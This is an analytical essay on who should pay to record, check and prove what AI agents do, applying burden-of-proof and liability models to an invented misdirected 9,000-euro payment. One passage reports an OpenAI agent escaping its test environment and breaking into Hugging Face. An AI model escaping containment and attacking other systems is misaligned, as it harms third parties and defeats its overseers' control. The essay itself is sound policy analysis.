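# Who should bear the cost of verifying what AI agents do and produce

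## What has to be verified, what it costs and who could pay

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or moving money, with little step-by-step human direction. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes agents, which plan and carry out tasks, from the language models inside them, which produce content on request. Businesses already use agents for routine work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 13 of which automate business workflows.

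After an agent acts, someone may need to check whether it kept to its permissions and whether the result is right. That takes staff time, software and sometimes lawyers. The developer, the deployer or an affected party could pay for it. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the model or the agent software. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and gives it its tools, permissions and task. An affected party is anyone who bears the effects of the agent's action or output without having deployed it.

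In an invented example, a firm uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads an invoice for 9,000 euros and sends the money to the wrong supplier account. The firm blames the software, and the developer blames the firm's settings. The unpaid supplier can see from its bank statement that nothing arrived, and it can still ask the firm for its money because a debt normally survives a payment to the wrong account. But it has no access to either company's records, so it cannot find out what went wrong, and it waits while they argue over who should cover the loss.

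### The questions a verifier has to answer

Anyone looking into that payment has to establish which agent acted, for whom, what it was authorized to do, what it did, and whether its output was correct. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered.

Even the agent's identity can be hard to establish. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), when an agent calls another system on a user's behalf, that system's log often looks the same as if the user had made the call. The bank's log might show only that the transfer was ordered with a bookkeeper's credentials. On authority, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human who answers for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a particular permission for a limited time. The firm plainly owns its agent in this sense, but it may not have given the agent permission to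 pay accounts it had never paid before.

Some payment systems for agents now record authority directly. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user approves a transaction by signing a mandate tied to its contents. Such a mandate would show whether the firm had approved this payment to this account, but not whether the account was the right one. Authority is harder to trace when agents hand work to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no system in production that can establish who authorised the last action in such a chain, and cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into traffic between agents.

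A verifier can also know what the agent did without knowing whether it was right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome whenever one agent gives another a task. That covers most of what a verifier wants. But in its sample format the outcome can only be "completed", "failed" or "rejected", so a log in that format would list the 9,000-euro transfer as completed.

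Outputs and actions need different checks. If the agent had only written a report listing which invoices to pay and where, a clerk could have compared it with the invoices before anyone relied on it, and could have repeated the check a month later because the text would not have changed. A payment takes effect when the bank executes it, so a later check can start a repair but can't prevent the error. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) remark in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint placed after a payment "records consent too late". An action must also be authorised. An agent could pay the right supplier the right sum and still exceed its spending limit, and a checker would need the record of the agent's permissions to notice. In the invoice case, the transfer was an action and the account number was an output, which a comparison with the firm's supplier list could have tested for almost nothing.

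### Recording, checking and proof

Recording cost is the cost of creating and keeping records of an agent's actions, whether or not anyone disputes them. Checking cost is the cost of testing an action or output before relying on it or soon after. Proof cost is the cost of establishing what an agent did and whether it had permission, once there is a dispute.

Checking what an agent did and proving it serve different audiences. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable agent records, treats knowing what happened and proving it to third parties as separate problems. The firm's bookkeeper may see within minutes that the agent chose the wrong account. Convincing the developer takes more work, because the developer has good reason to doubt a log that the firm kept itself.

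Saving on one of these costs tends to raise another. Shi and DiFranzo, writing about verification work in general, say that it "does not vanish. It moves." A deployer that keeps thin records saves a little every day, but when a dispute comes, investigators have to reconstruct the event from bank statements, emails and memory. A deployer that skips checks lets more errors through, and some of those errors become disputes. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that a deployer could in theory avoid damage by verifying every output by hand, but would lose much of the agent's benefit. Recording everything also has a drawback, since full logs can expose workers' actions, customers' data and login credentials to people who have no need to see them.

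These costs also fall on different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm's agent makes 10,000 payments a year, one of which ends in a dispute, and that better records would cost 2 cents a payment, or 200 euros a year. If those records make it 2,000 euros cheaper to prove what happened in the dispute, they are well worth having. But if the firm pays the 200 euros and the supplier saves the 2,000, the firm has little reason to buy them.

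Proof costs on that scale are plausible. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a case about a disabled boy's schooling, cites an estimate that such disputes cost schools about 8,000 to 12,000 dollars per hearing around 2000, even though the hearings are deliberately informal. A dispute over 9,000 euros could therefore cost as much as the sum at stake.

### What each party can see and change

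The evidence about the payment is held in several places. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party holds when an agent depends on a vendor-hosted model. The vendor's log contains the model's input and output text, the time and the customer's account. It does not show the agent's tools, its surroundings or what happened in the outside world. The deployer controls the objectives, instructions and tools, and may alter content before it reaches the model. The affected party usually sees little beyond the harm.

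Their power to change things is divided similarly. A developer can improve how the software reads invoices, or add a confirmation step for new accounts. A deployer can restrict which accounts the agent may pay and have a clerk approve additions. The supplier can print its account number clearly on the invoice.

In practice "the developer" is often two companies, one supplying the model and the other the software around it. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They describe an agent that a business configures on an agent platform as a joint product, in which neither the platform's provider nor the business fully controls or sees the other's contribution. So the firm and the developer in the invoice case may both be sincere.

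Outsiders are worse off. As of the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI for 21 of the 30 agents, and only 7 published stable identifiers that a website could use to verify them. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 contained a clear explanation of how the system traces an agent's actions, but only one contained a clear explanation of how a person could challenge an action. That gap is wide, although a single coder did most of the rating and a company may have a complaints procedure that it does not publish.

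Technical skill does not close this gap. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the traffic. Chocron and colleagues report that the link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged. They accept that investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, financial trails and legal process, but they worry about the volume of cases, because each needs its own inquiry across several organisations.

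### Who loses when the evidence runs short

If the firm sues the developer, procedural rules decide which of them has to spend money on proof.

The burden of production is the duty to bring evidence on a point or lose on it. If the firm offers no evidence that the software chose the wrong account, the judge can reject the claim without weighing the two explanations. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required level of confidence. If the evidence for bad software is exactly as strong as the evidence for bad settings, the firm loses because it brought the claim. A presumption requires a court to treat a fact as true until the other side disproves it. For instance, a legislature could require courts to presume a software fault whenever the deployer shows that it followed the developer's setup instructions.

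Presumptions differ in strength. *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would only require the developer to bring evidence of another cause, and the firm would still have to persuade the court. The version applied by the North Dakota courts would require the developer to prove that the software was not at fault.

The schooling case shows that the burden of persuasion can decide the outcome. An administrative judge placed it on the parents and ruled for the school district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district, and the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief, but noted that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

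The Court considered the parents' most plausible argument to be that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. It replied that this principle has many exceptions and that the parents had other protections. They could inspect all the school's records on their child, obtain an independent evaluation at public expense, and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. The supplier in the invoice case starts with no comparable protections. One reading of the decision is that a legal system can leave the burden of proof where it usually falls if it opens the records, but has a stronger reason to move it if the records stay closed.

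### Where the cost should fall

Economic analysis of law usually starts by placing the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party, often called the cheapest or least-cost avoider, will then pay for precautions as long as they cost less than the harm they prevent.

People who accept the principle disagree about whom it applies to. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, generally places responsibility on the developer, which chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the expense through its prices. The think tank interface points to the law on self-driving cars, which shifts responsibility towards manufacturers and software developers as the person in the car has less control over the driving. The Cato Institute, another think tank, thinks a securities firm that uses a generic model is far more likely than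 the model's developer to be able to prevent securities violations at the lower cost, partly because the firm can rely on its own compliance team.

These authors differ partly because they have different deployments in mind. Herbosch, too, wants a user's responsibility to grow with the user's capacity to make an informed choice. *Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility by type of failure. It holds the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's scope and for missing logs, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.

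The principle is hard to apply to the invoice case because the parties dispute what happened. If the software misread a clearly printed account number, the developer could probably have avoided the loss most cheaply, but if the firm had switched off a confirmation step for new accounts, the firm could have. A court cannot decide between them until somebody has paid the proof cost. A rule that names the payer in advance, by type of agent or type of error, avoids much of that expense but will sometimes name the wrong party. The party that can prevent an error most cheaply may also not be the one that can record it most cheaply. The developer may be best placed to make the software read invoices properly, while the firm, which controls the tools and settings, can keep the fuller record.

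Fairness to people who never chose the agent is a separate consideration from cost. Herbosch gives the examples of a patient whose doctor uses an agent to read scans and a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. People who do not know that an agent is involved cannot take precautions against it, so leaving the loss with them prevents nothing. In that case, fairness and low cost both favor placing the loss on someone else. The two can conflict when the affected party can check at low cost. The supplier, for example, is the first to know that it has not been paid. It seems reasonable to expect it to report that, and much less reasonable to expect it to pay for reconstructing what another company's software did.

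Ability to pay also matters. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, quotes a California judge's argument from 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. The study also illustrates what happens when people blame something that has no money. In a scenario about a leaked manuscript, three participants each gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Somebody has to take over the system's 15%, which is 1,350 euros on a loss of 9,000 euros. If the deployer does, its share rises to 55%, and if the victim does, their compensation shrinks.

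A party that pays only because it is rich may be unable to prevent harm, though, and insurance can weaken the incentive to take care. *Delegation Rights* treats compulsory insurance or a bond as an option only for high-risk providers. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the loss through mandatory insurance schemes or subsidies where agents bring public benefits that developers and deployers cannot charge for.

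Different parts of this problem need different kinds of evidence. Economic models can show who would have an incentive to keep records or to check under a particular rule, given assumptions about what each party knows, but they do not supply the actual costs. The law of evidence determines what a court will accept, including authentication (showing that a record is what the party offering it says it is) and chain of custody (the documented history of who held it). Engineering determines what a tamper-evident log, which reveals later alteration or deletion, can and cannot establish. Court cases show who obtains the records, but only for disputes that reach a court. Statutes set who must record and who must prove, whether or not that division works well. The best evidence on how such divisions work comes from payments, securities markets and pollution audits, where similar rules have been in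 force for years. Spending figures show who pays for checking agents now, which may be a poor guide to who should.

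## Economic models of who should produce the evidence

A court usually cannot find out for itself whether an agent exceeded its authority, so it relies on the parties to bring evidence, and one of them has to pay for that. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which party should do so if the aim is to keep the cost of the dispute low. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production, and treat how sure the court must be as a separate question.

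### The Hay and Spier condition

Hay and Spier model a dispute in which a claimant says that some event X happened and the defendant denies it. They assume that both parties can obtain evidence that shows whether X happened, and that both already know what it contains. They also assume that the court sees either all of this evidence or none of it, and that presenting it costs little enough that a party will do so whenever it needs to in order to win. In the basic model, nobody settles out of court.

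If the claimant carries the burden of proof, the defendant has no reason to present evidence. Evidence that X happened would hurt the defendant's case, and evidence that X did not happen would add nothing, because the claimant would have nothing to show and would lose anyway. The claimant must therefore present the evidence itself, and does so only when the evidence proves X. The roles are reversed if the defendant carries the burden. Either way, only the party with the burden pays for evidence, and only when the evidence supports its case.

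The expected cost of each arrangement follows directly. With the burden on the claimant, it is the probability of X times the claimant's cost of showing X. With the burden on the defendant, it is the probability that X did not happen times the defendant's cost of showing that. So the claimant should carry the burden if

P(X) × claimant's cost of showing X < P(not X) × defendant's cost of showing not-X.

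The right party wins under both arrangements, so within this model the choice affects only the bill.

P(X) is the court's estimate of how likely X is before it sees the evidence. It combines how common X is in general with how strongly the undisputed facts point to it. A surgical tool left inside a patient points strongly to carelessness, while a failed operation may not. In Hay and Spier's example, the claimant's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's and people obey the law 90% of the time. The claimant should still carry the burden unless the undisputed facts are at least six times as likely after a breach as after compliance. They think this explains why claimants normally carry the burden.

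The exceptions they discuss often involve a party that holds the evidence. In US tax disputes, the taxpayer has to produce evidence about their own finances. A business that looks after someone else's goods has to explain how they were damaged, and a debtor who claims to have paid has to show the receipt. A deployer that keeps the only full record of its agent's actions is in a similar position.

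Discovery lets each party demand the other's documents, but Hay and Spier argue that its costs are themselves costs of presenting evidence. If the defendant knows which files matter and the claimant does not, the claimant may sensibly search all of them, because it has no reason to believe the defendant's assurance that a particular file is useless, even when the assurance is true. Giving the defendant the burden avoids that search.

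### The misdirected payment in numbers

The condition gives a clear answer for the misdirected 9,000-euro payment once it is given figures, and those used here are invented for illustration. Suppose the missing money caused the supplier a further loss of 9,000 euros, which it can recover from the firm only if the agent exceeded its authority (X). Suppose also that X is true in 30% of such disputes, and that the supplier would have to spend 4,000 euros on lawyers and an expert to prove it. Showing that the agent stayed within its permissions costs a firm with good logs 200 euros and a firm without logs 6,000 euros.

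| | Expected cost if the supplier carries the burden | Expected cost if the firm carries it | Who should carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good logs | 0.3 × 4,000 = 1,200 euros | 0.7 × 200 = 140 euros | The firm |
| No logs | 0.3 × 4,000 = 1,200 euros | 0.7 × 6,000 = 4,200 euros | The supplier |

The answer reverses once the firm's proof cost passes about 1,700 euros. A court that applied the condition to the parties' actual costs in each case would therefore give firms a reason to keep bad records. Under the model's assumptions, the firm loses the 9,000 euros whenever X is true, with or without logs. If it keeps logs, it also pays for the recording and spends an average of 140 euros per dispute on proof. If it keeps none, it avoids both expenses and the supplier bears an expected 1,200 euros. Hay and Spier don't address this problem because they take the parties' costs as given.

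Recording also costs money, say 5 cents per action. The cheapest arrangement costs 140 euros per dispute with logs and 1,200 euros without them, so logs save 1,060 euros per dispute, enough to record 21,200 actions. Logging therefore pays for itself if there is more than one dispute per 21,200 actions.

A firm whose agent makes 10,000 payments a year, one of them disputed, would spend 500 euros on records to save 1,060. But a single payment may involve twenty steps, such as opening the invoice and looking up the supplier. If the firm recorded every step, it would spend 10,000 euros to save the same 1,060. On these figures, it should record the payments and the permissions behind them, and it would need some other reason to record the other steps.

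### When the claimant does not know what happened

The assumption that both sides know the evidence fits AI agents badly, because outsiders such as the supplier rarely see the records. Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997) models the case where the parties are unsure. The party with the burden then presents evidence only if its estimated chance of success, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of presenting it.

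The supplier has a 30% chance of winning 9,000 euros, so its claim is worth 2,700 euros on average, but proving it costs 4,000 euros. The supplier therefore gives up, even in the 30% of cases where it is right. The claim would be worth pursuing only if the loss were more than 13,333 euros. Hay counts valid claims that are abandoned as error costs and adds them to the cost of the proceedings.

This makes poor records far more attractive to the firm. It can expect to pay 2,840 euros per dispute (2,700 in compensation and 140 in proof costs) if it keeps logs and bears the burden of proof, but nothing if it keeps no logs and the burden falls on a supplier that does not know what happened.

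Hay also explains why courts hesitate to put the burden on defendants. If claimants always knew whether they were right, and every case went to judgment, nobody would bring a bad claim, and the defendant could carry the burden at no cost because it would never have reason to produce evidence. But claimants are often unsure, and some bring claims they know are bad in the hope of a settlement. In Hay's example, a blameless defendant that would have to spend 25 to prove its case will pay up to 25 to settle.

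In the invoice case, a blameless firm with good logs would pay at most 200 euros to settle such a claim, while one without logs might pay up to 6,000. Good logs therefore reduce the main risk of putting the burden on deployers, which gives a firm that expects to carry the burden another reason to keep them.

### How the burden affects care

Deployers also decide how carefully to run their agents long before any dispute. Hay and Spier find that, under their assumptions, the burden of proof does not affect this decision as long as the law demands only precautions that are worth their cost. Defendants then pay compensation if and only if they were careless, whoever has to produce the evidence. Hay and Spier make no claim about how far this holds in practice.

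*Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2022) shows that the result fails when a party can be right but unable to prove it. If the victim has to prove carelessness, the rule gradually becomes one of no liability as proof gets harder, and injurers lose their reason to take care. If the injurer has to prove that it was careful, the rule instead becomes strict liability, under which the injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It still gains from taking care, because it then causes less harm.

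Suppose the firm can add a confirmation step for new accounts at a cost of 3 euros a payment. The step cuts the chance of a 9,000-euro loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, so it prevents an expected 7.20 euros of harm a payment, more than twice its cost. If the supplier has to prove the firm careless, suppose that doing so costs it 4,000 euros. When the supplier would fail to prove real carelessness more than about 56% of the time, it can expect to recover less than it spends, so it stops suing. The firm can then drop the step without consequences. If the firm has to prove its own care instead, the conditions that Guerra and colleagues derive imply that it keeps the step however hard the proof becomes.

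Their result depends on fairly honest evidence. If injurers can easily fake proof of care, a reversed burden also ends up amounting to no liability. Guerra and colleagues expect the other side's scrutiny to limit such falsification. That expectation is less plausible for AI agents, because a deployer may write and store the only log, and a supplier who has never seen the system will struggle to spot a missing or altered entry. A reversed burden is much safer if the deployer cannot change its records without detection.

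Burdens of proof may lead people to record more. Guerra and colleagues report that presumptions of negligence in some European countries led drivers to widely adopt dashcams and black boxes. But insurers were also offering discounts for the devices, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the presumptions.

### Reversed burdens and strict liability

*Burden of Proof and Strict Liability* (Gómez, 2001) argues that reversing the burden of proof and imposing strict liability are distinct policies. Lawyers sometimes treat them as versions of the same policy because a reversed burden can become strict liability, a view Gómez attributes to European courts, above all the Spanish Supreme Court. Strict liability suits activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, because it gives operators a reason to do less of them. An accident in such an activity is weak evidence of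 carelessness, so reversing the burden would make many careful defendants pay to prove their care.

Under Gómez's condition, reversing the burden of proof saves money if the product of three ratios is greater than 1. The ratios are how many times more likely the accident is with carelessness than without it, the odds of carelessness in that activity, and the victim's cost of proof divided by the injurer's.

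Suppose one deployer in ten is careless, which gives odds of 1 to 9. If a bill-paying agent sends money to the wrong account ten times as often under a careless deployer, multiplying the odds by ten gives about 1.1, so reversal is just worthwhile even when both sides face equal proof costs. A share-trading agent might lose money only 1.2 times as often under a careless deployer, because markets are risky for everyone. Reversal would then save money only if the victim's proof cost were more than 7.5 times the deployer's. If proof costs the victim 4,000 euros and the deployer 200, the ratio is 20, so even the trading firm should carry the burden if it has good logs. Gómez accepts that a large enough difference in costs can justify reversal for a dangerous activity, but sees little connection between how dangerous an activity is and how much the costs differ.

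Gómez also finds that a reversed burden can discourage care when courts award only the part of the harm that proper care would have prevented. A careless defendant then pays less, while a careful one still has to pay to prove its care. Suppose the confirmation step costs 6.50 euros per payment instead of 3. It is still worth having, since it prevents 7.20 euros of harm. But a careful firm without logs also faces a 1 in 5,000 chance of spending 6,000 euros on proof, which adds 1.20 euros per payment and makes the step unprofitable. Good logs reduce that added cost to 4 cents, so the firm keeps the step.

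### How strong the evidence should be

Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) examines how strong the evidence must be before a court imposes liability, a question that Hay and Spier set aside. In ordinary US civil cases, the claimant has to show that its version is more likely than not. Kaplow instead considers how a stricter or looser requirement would affect behaviour. A looser one deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones.

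In one of Kaplow's examples, a slightly looser requirement raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, which deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from it. If each act would have caused 300 in harm, society gains about 195 for each one deterred. The same change might raise the expected penalty for a similar-looking harmless act from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each of those deterred. The looser requirement is then worth adopting unless it deters about 18 or more harmless acts for every harmful one.

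For AI agents, the harmless acts would include careful deployments that look bad afterwards because the records are incomplete. Requiring less proof might lead careless firms to tighten their agents' permissions, but it might also lead some careful firms to stop using agents that do more good than harm. Kaplow concludes that the best requirement may be far above or far below "more likely than not". To find it, a court or legislature would need to know seven quantities: the harm that the harmful acts do and, for harmful and harmless acts separately, how much the expected penalty changes, how many people are close to changing their minds about acting, and what those people would give up by not acting.

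### Shaping the record, or avoiding one

A party may be able to choose what its records contain, as well as whether to keep them. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies this for AI that acts as a doctor. Courts, insurers and regulators can assign responsibility based only on records the law lets them use, such as the AI's inputs, logs, warnings and prescriptions. If those records distinguish the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease, strong liability for the AI's errors gives the right incentives. If the records are too coarse for that, the ideal rule may be out of reach, because payments that make the AI's provider careful would also protect patients from the results of ignoring their treatment.

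Similarly, if the record of the invoice payment contains only the final transfer, nobody can tell whether the software misread the account number or the firm had switched off a check. Making the developer pay for every misdirected transfer would encourage it to improve the software, but would also insure the firm against losses from its own bad settings.

Chan adds that AI developers can design the records on which their future liability depends, and calls this algorithmic defensive design. A developer of payment software could log every warning the software showed the user but keep no record of how it chose the account. The log would be accurate but still favour the developer. Chan's model shows in theory that developers of medical AI have this incentive, but does not establish how often they act on it.

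A developer can also avoid learning about its product's dangers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that a company that tests its product for dangers creates evidence for future claimants. The results may help them prove what caused an injury, and may show that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Diligent testing can also help a company's defence, and Ramakrishnan does not think that AI companies act purely from self-interest. But regulators often press makers of other dangerous products to test and disclose, and Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI development.

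Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could make this problem worse, even though the claimant would no longer have to prove carelessness. A developer can offer a model through its own servers, which can log each use, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it privately. If a criminal uses a published model for a cyberattack, the victim often can't show which model it was. Publication therefore protects the developer from claims even when it is the riskier choice. Under a negligence rule, the developer has to weigh that protection against the chance that a jury will find the publication itself careless, but strict liability removes that deterrent.

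In Guerra and colleagues' model, strict liability preserves the incentive to take care because the victim knows who caused the harm. This assumption limits how far the result applies, since a developer or deployer may escape liability altogether where poor records hide the cause.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is an adverse inference, in which the court assumes that evidence a party fails to produce would have hurt its case. Hay and Spier's model supports this inference. If the court knows that the defendant has conclusive evidence and could have won by showing it had it been favourable, the defendant's silence suggests that the evidence favours the claimant. This holds whatever standard of proof the court applies.

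The logic works only if the evidence exists. A firm that never kept logs has nothing to hold back, so its silence is much less informative. An innocent firm that skipped logging to save 5 cents an action would be just as silent as a guilty one. Courts can penalise a party for losing or destroying records, but these penalties do little when nobody had a duty to create the records.

A stronger remedy would assign the burden of proof based on what proof would have cost with good records. In the invoice case, the court would treat the firm's proof cost as 200 euros whether or not the firm had kept logs. The firm would then always carry the burden, and not keeping logs would raise its own expected proof cost from 140 to 4,200 euros per dispute.

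On the same figures, though, this remedy can lead the firm to log too much. Keeping logs would save the firm 4,060 euros per dispute, so it would keep them even with only one dispute per 81,200 actions. But logging reduces total costs only if there is at least one dispute per 21,200 actions. Between those two rates, the firm would pay for logs that cost more than they save overall. Some of that extra logging may still be worthwhile, because the 21,200 figure leaves out the valid claims that suppliers abandon and the precautions that firms drop as a result.

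The remedy has practical weaknesses too. A court would have to decide which records a sensible firm would have kept and what they would have cost, and hindsight makes the need for a missing record look obvious. For claims below 6,000 euros, a blameless firm without logs would do better to pay the claim than to prove its case, so it would in effect face strict liability. A firm could also satisfy the rule with logs it had altered.

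Ramakrishnan proposes a remedy that relies less on the developer's records. If a model behaves in a way that resembles a serious human wrong, or plainly falls short of what people can expect of it, the jury could infer negligence by the developer without further proof. A court could go further and require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. This would spare the injured person much of the cost of proof, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm. It would also give claimants less reason to investigate a company's conduct, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that such investigations have helped to expose dangerous products. Ramakrishnan still supports the inference, partly because it seems wrong to make someone whose claim is very probably valid pay for information that benefits everyone else.

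None of these liability rules removes developers' incentive to avoid testing, so Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation in advance, with public bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate their risks. A legal duty to keep records would similarly take the decision away from the party that benefits from not having them. But a uniform duty would also cover agents that hardly ever cause disputes. At one dispute per million actions, recording would cost 50,000 euros for every 1,060 euros it saved on proof.

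### The missing measurements

In the invoice example with good logs, the firm should carry the burden as long as its agent overstepped in more than about 5% of disputes. Without logs, the supplier should carry it unless the agent overstepped in more than 60%. Between those values, who should carry the burden depends on the logs, so a rough estimate of the percentage would be enough.

The costs of proof need closer measurement. If the supplier could read the firm's logs and prove its case for 400 euros instead of 4,000, its expected cost would fall to 120 euros, slightly below the firm's 140. Opening the records would then work about as well as moving the burden of proof. A legislature choosing between those policies would need to know what it costs an outsider to understand an agent's log, which cannot be derived from any of these models. It would also need to know the number of disputes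 per action, since whether the logs are worth keeping depends on it.

Hay accepts that courts cannot calculate such costs precisely but argues that a rough assessment is better than none. Kaplow is more cautious and notes that the evidence needed for sensible recommendations in particular settings is not readily available. Court files would be misleading for some of it, because a supplier that cannot afford to prove its case never files one. Decided cases may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents overstep. Even with better data, Hay's calculation needs a value for the harm done when a valid claim fails and another for when a blameless firm pays, and people who agree on every cost in euros may still disagree about those values.

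## Economic models of who should check before relying on an agent

A clerk who compared the account number with the firm's supplier list would have stopped the 9,000-euro payment. But a firm has little reason to pay a clerk to do this unless it expects to bear the loss when the number is wrong. Liability law therefore affects how much deployers spend on checking, and how much developers spend on accuracy, which reduces the need for checking.

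De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) study both decisions together in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. Their model concerns an expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who takes advice from an AI. A firm that reviews its agent's proposed payments before releasing them is in much the same position. The model does not fit an agent that pays without waiting for approval, because a check would come too late to stop the payment.

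### An expert, an AI and a check

The expert, whom De Chiara and colleagues call the operator, corresponds to the deployer of an agent. The expert chooses between a safe option, which brings no gain and harms nobody, and a risky one, which brings a gain V. With probability q, the risky option also causes someone else harm H, which is larger than V. For example, an architect might choose between a proven design and an innovative one. If harm occurs, the expert also suffers a loss d, mainly to reputation, that no court can shift to anyone else.

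The AI gives a favourable or unfavourable signal about the risky option. With probability ρ, called its accuracy, the AI draws on sound information and the signal is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and the signal is right half the time. An accuracy of 0.8 therefore means the signal is right 90% of the time. The developer can pay to raise the accuracy above a publicly known starting level, but the expert can't see whether it has done so.

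After a favourable signal, the probability that the risky option is harmless is

(1 + ρ)(1 − q) / [(1 + ρ)(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q].

With q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, this is 1.26 / 1.32, or about 95.5%, compared with 70% before the signal.

The expert can act on the AI's signal or first pay k to check it, for example by looking up the cases a legal AI cites. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never flags sound advice as one. If it exposes a hallucination, the expert ignores the signal and is back at 70%.

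### When a check is worth its cost

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with invented figures, treated here as thousands of euros to make them easier to follow. The risky option brings 4,000 euros, the possible harm is 20,000 euros, and the reputational loss is 4,000 euros. A check costs 200 euros and catches 80% of hallucinations. The danger q is 0.3, as above.

At an accuracy of 0.8, about 15% of favourable signals are hallucinations, so a check exposes one about 12% of the time. The deployer then drops the risky option. Without usable advice, that option loses an average of 3,200 euros (a 30% chance of losing 24,000, less the gain of 4,000). Avoiding it 12% of the time is worth about 388 euros, so the check is worth its 200 euros. In general, if the deployer would otherwise follow the advice, a check pays when

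m × (share of favourable signals that are hallucinations) × [q(H + d) − V] > k.

On these figures, a deployer that bears the whole harm should ignore the AI and take the safe option if the AI's accuracy is below about 14%. Between 14% and 89%, the deployer should check favourable signals, and above 89% it should follow them without checking.

The value of a check depends on how many errors it catches. At an accuracy of 0.8, a check that caught less than about 41% of hallucinations would not be worth 200 euros. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives reasons to expect poor checks in some fields. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects tumours from patterns that doctors cannot see, a doctor has little to check its answer against. People also trust machines too readily. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, a robot guided people through a simulated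 fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked one, even though the robot had already malfunctioned.

### Checking against accuracy

A deployer that has to pay for the harm weighs the same costs and benefits as society as a whole, so it checks and takes risks when it should. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because buyers can't see an improvement and won't pay for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the harm.

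If the developer has to pay, it invests in accuracy to reduce its expected bill, though less than would be ideal. The deployer then has only its reputation to lose. On the figures above, an unadvised risk brings the deployer 4,000 euros, against an average reputational loss of 1,200. The deployer never checks, because it would want to go ahead even if it knew that the AI had hallucinated.

The table shows the illustration's results under each rule. The gain is the average per use for everyone involved, after subtracting harm, reputational losses, the cost of checks and spending on accuracy.

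| Starting accuracy | If the deployer pays for harm | If the developer pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Deployer checks, accuracy stays at 50%, gain of 1,120 euros | No checks, accuracy rises to 63%, gain of 987 euros |
| 80% | Deployer checks, accuracy stays at 80%, gain of 2,044 euros | No checks, accuracy rises to 89%, gain of 2,189 euros |
| 90% | No checks, accuracy stays at 90%, gain of 2,360 euros | No checks, accuracy rises to 98%, gain of 2,601 euros |

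In the illustration, the better rule switches from making the deployer pay to making the developer pay at a starting accuracy of about 65%. Checks remain worth their cost up to 89%, but from 65% onwards the improvement in accuracy from making the developer pay is worth more than the checks it replaces. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that making the deployer pay can be better only where it leads to worthwhile checking, and that making the developer pay is always better once the starting accuracy is high enough. A legislature might therefore be right to put liability on deployers while a technology is poor and move it to developers later.

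The results are less clear-cut when the deployer has more reputation to lose. If its reputational loss is 20,000 euros instead of 4,000, the deployer checks when the AI's accuracy is between about 10% and 83%, even if the developer pays for the harm. The ideal range is 25% to 96%, so the deployer checks too little when the AI is very accurate. When the AI is inaccurate, the deployer checks advice it should have ignored, and sometimes goes on to take the risk. Under other conditions, a deployer that knows it won't check avoids the AI entirely and takes too few risks.

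Better starting technology can also crowd out useful checking and leave people worse off. Suppose again that the developer pays and the reputational loss is 20,000 euros. At a starting accuracy of 81.5%, the deployer checks, the developer makes a small improvement, and the average gain is about 2,061 euros. At 81.6%, the deployer stops checking. The developer now pays for all the hallucinations that checks used to catch, so it spends much more on accuracy and raises it to 91%. The AI is more accurate, but the average gain falls slightly, to about 2,031 euros.

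Better checkers can have a similar effect. If the deployer catches 80% of hallucinations, each improvement in accuracy saves the developer only a fifth of the compensation it would save if nobody checked, so the developer may invest too little in accuracy.

### Excusing deployers that check

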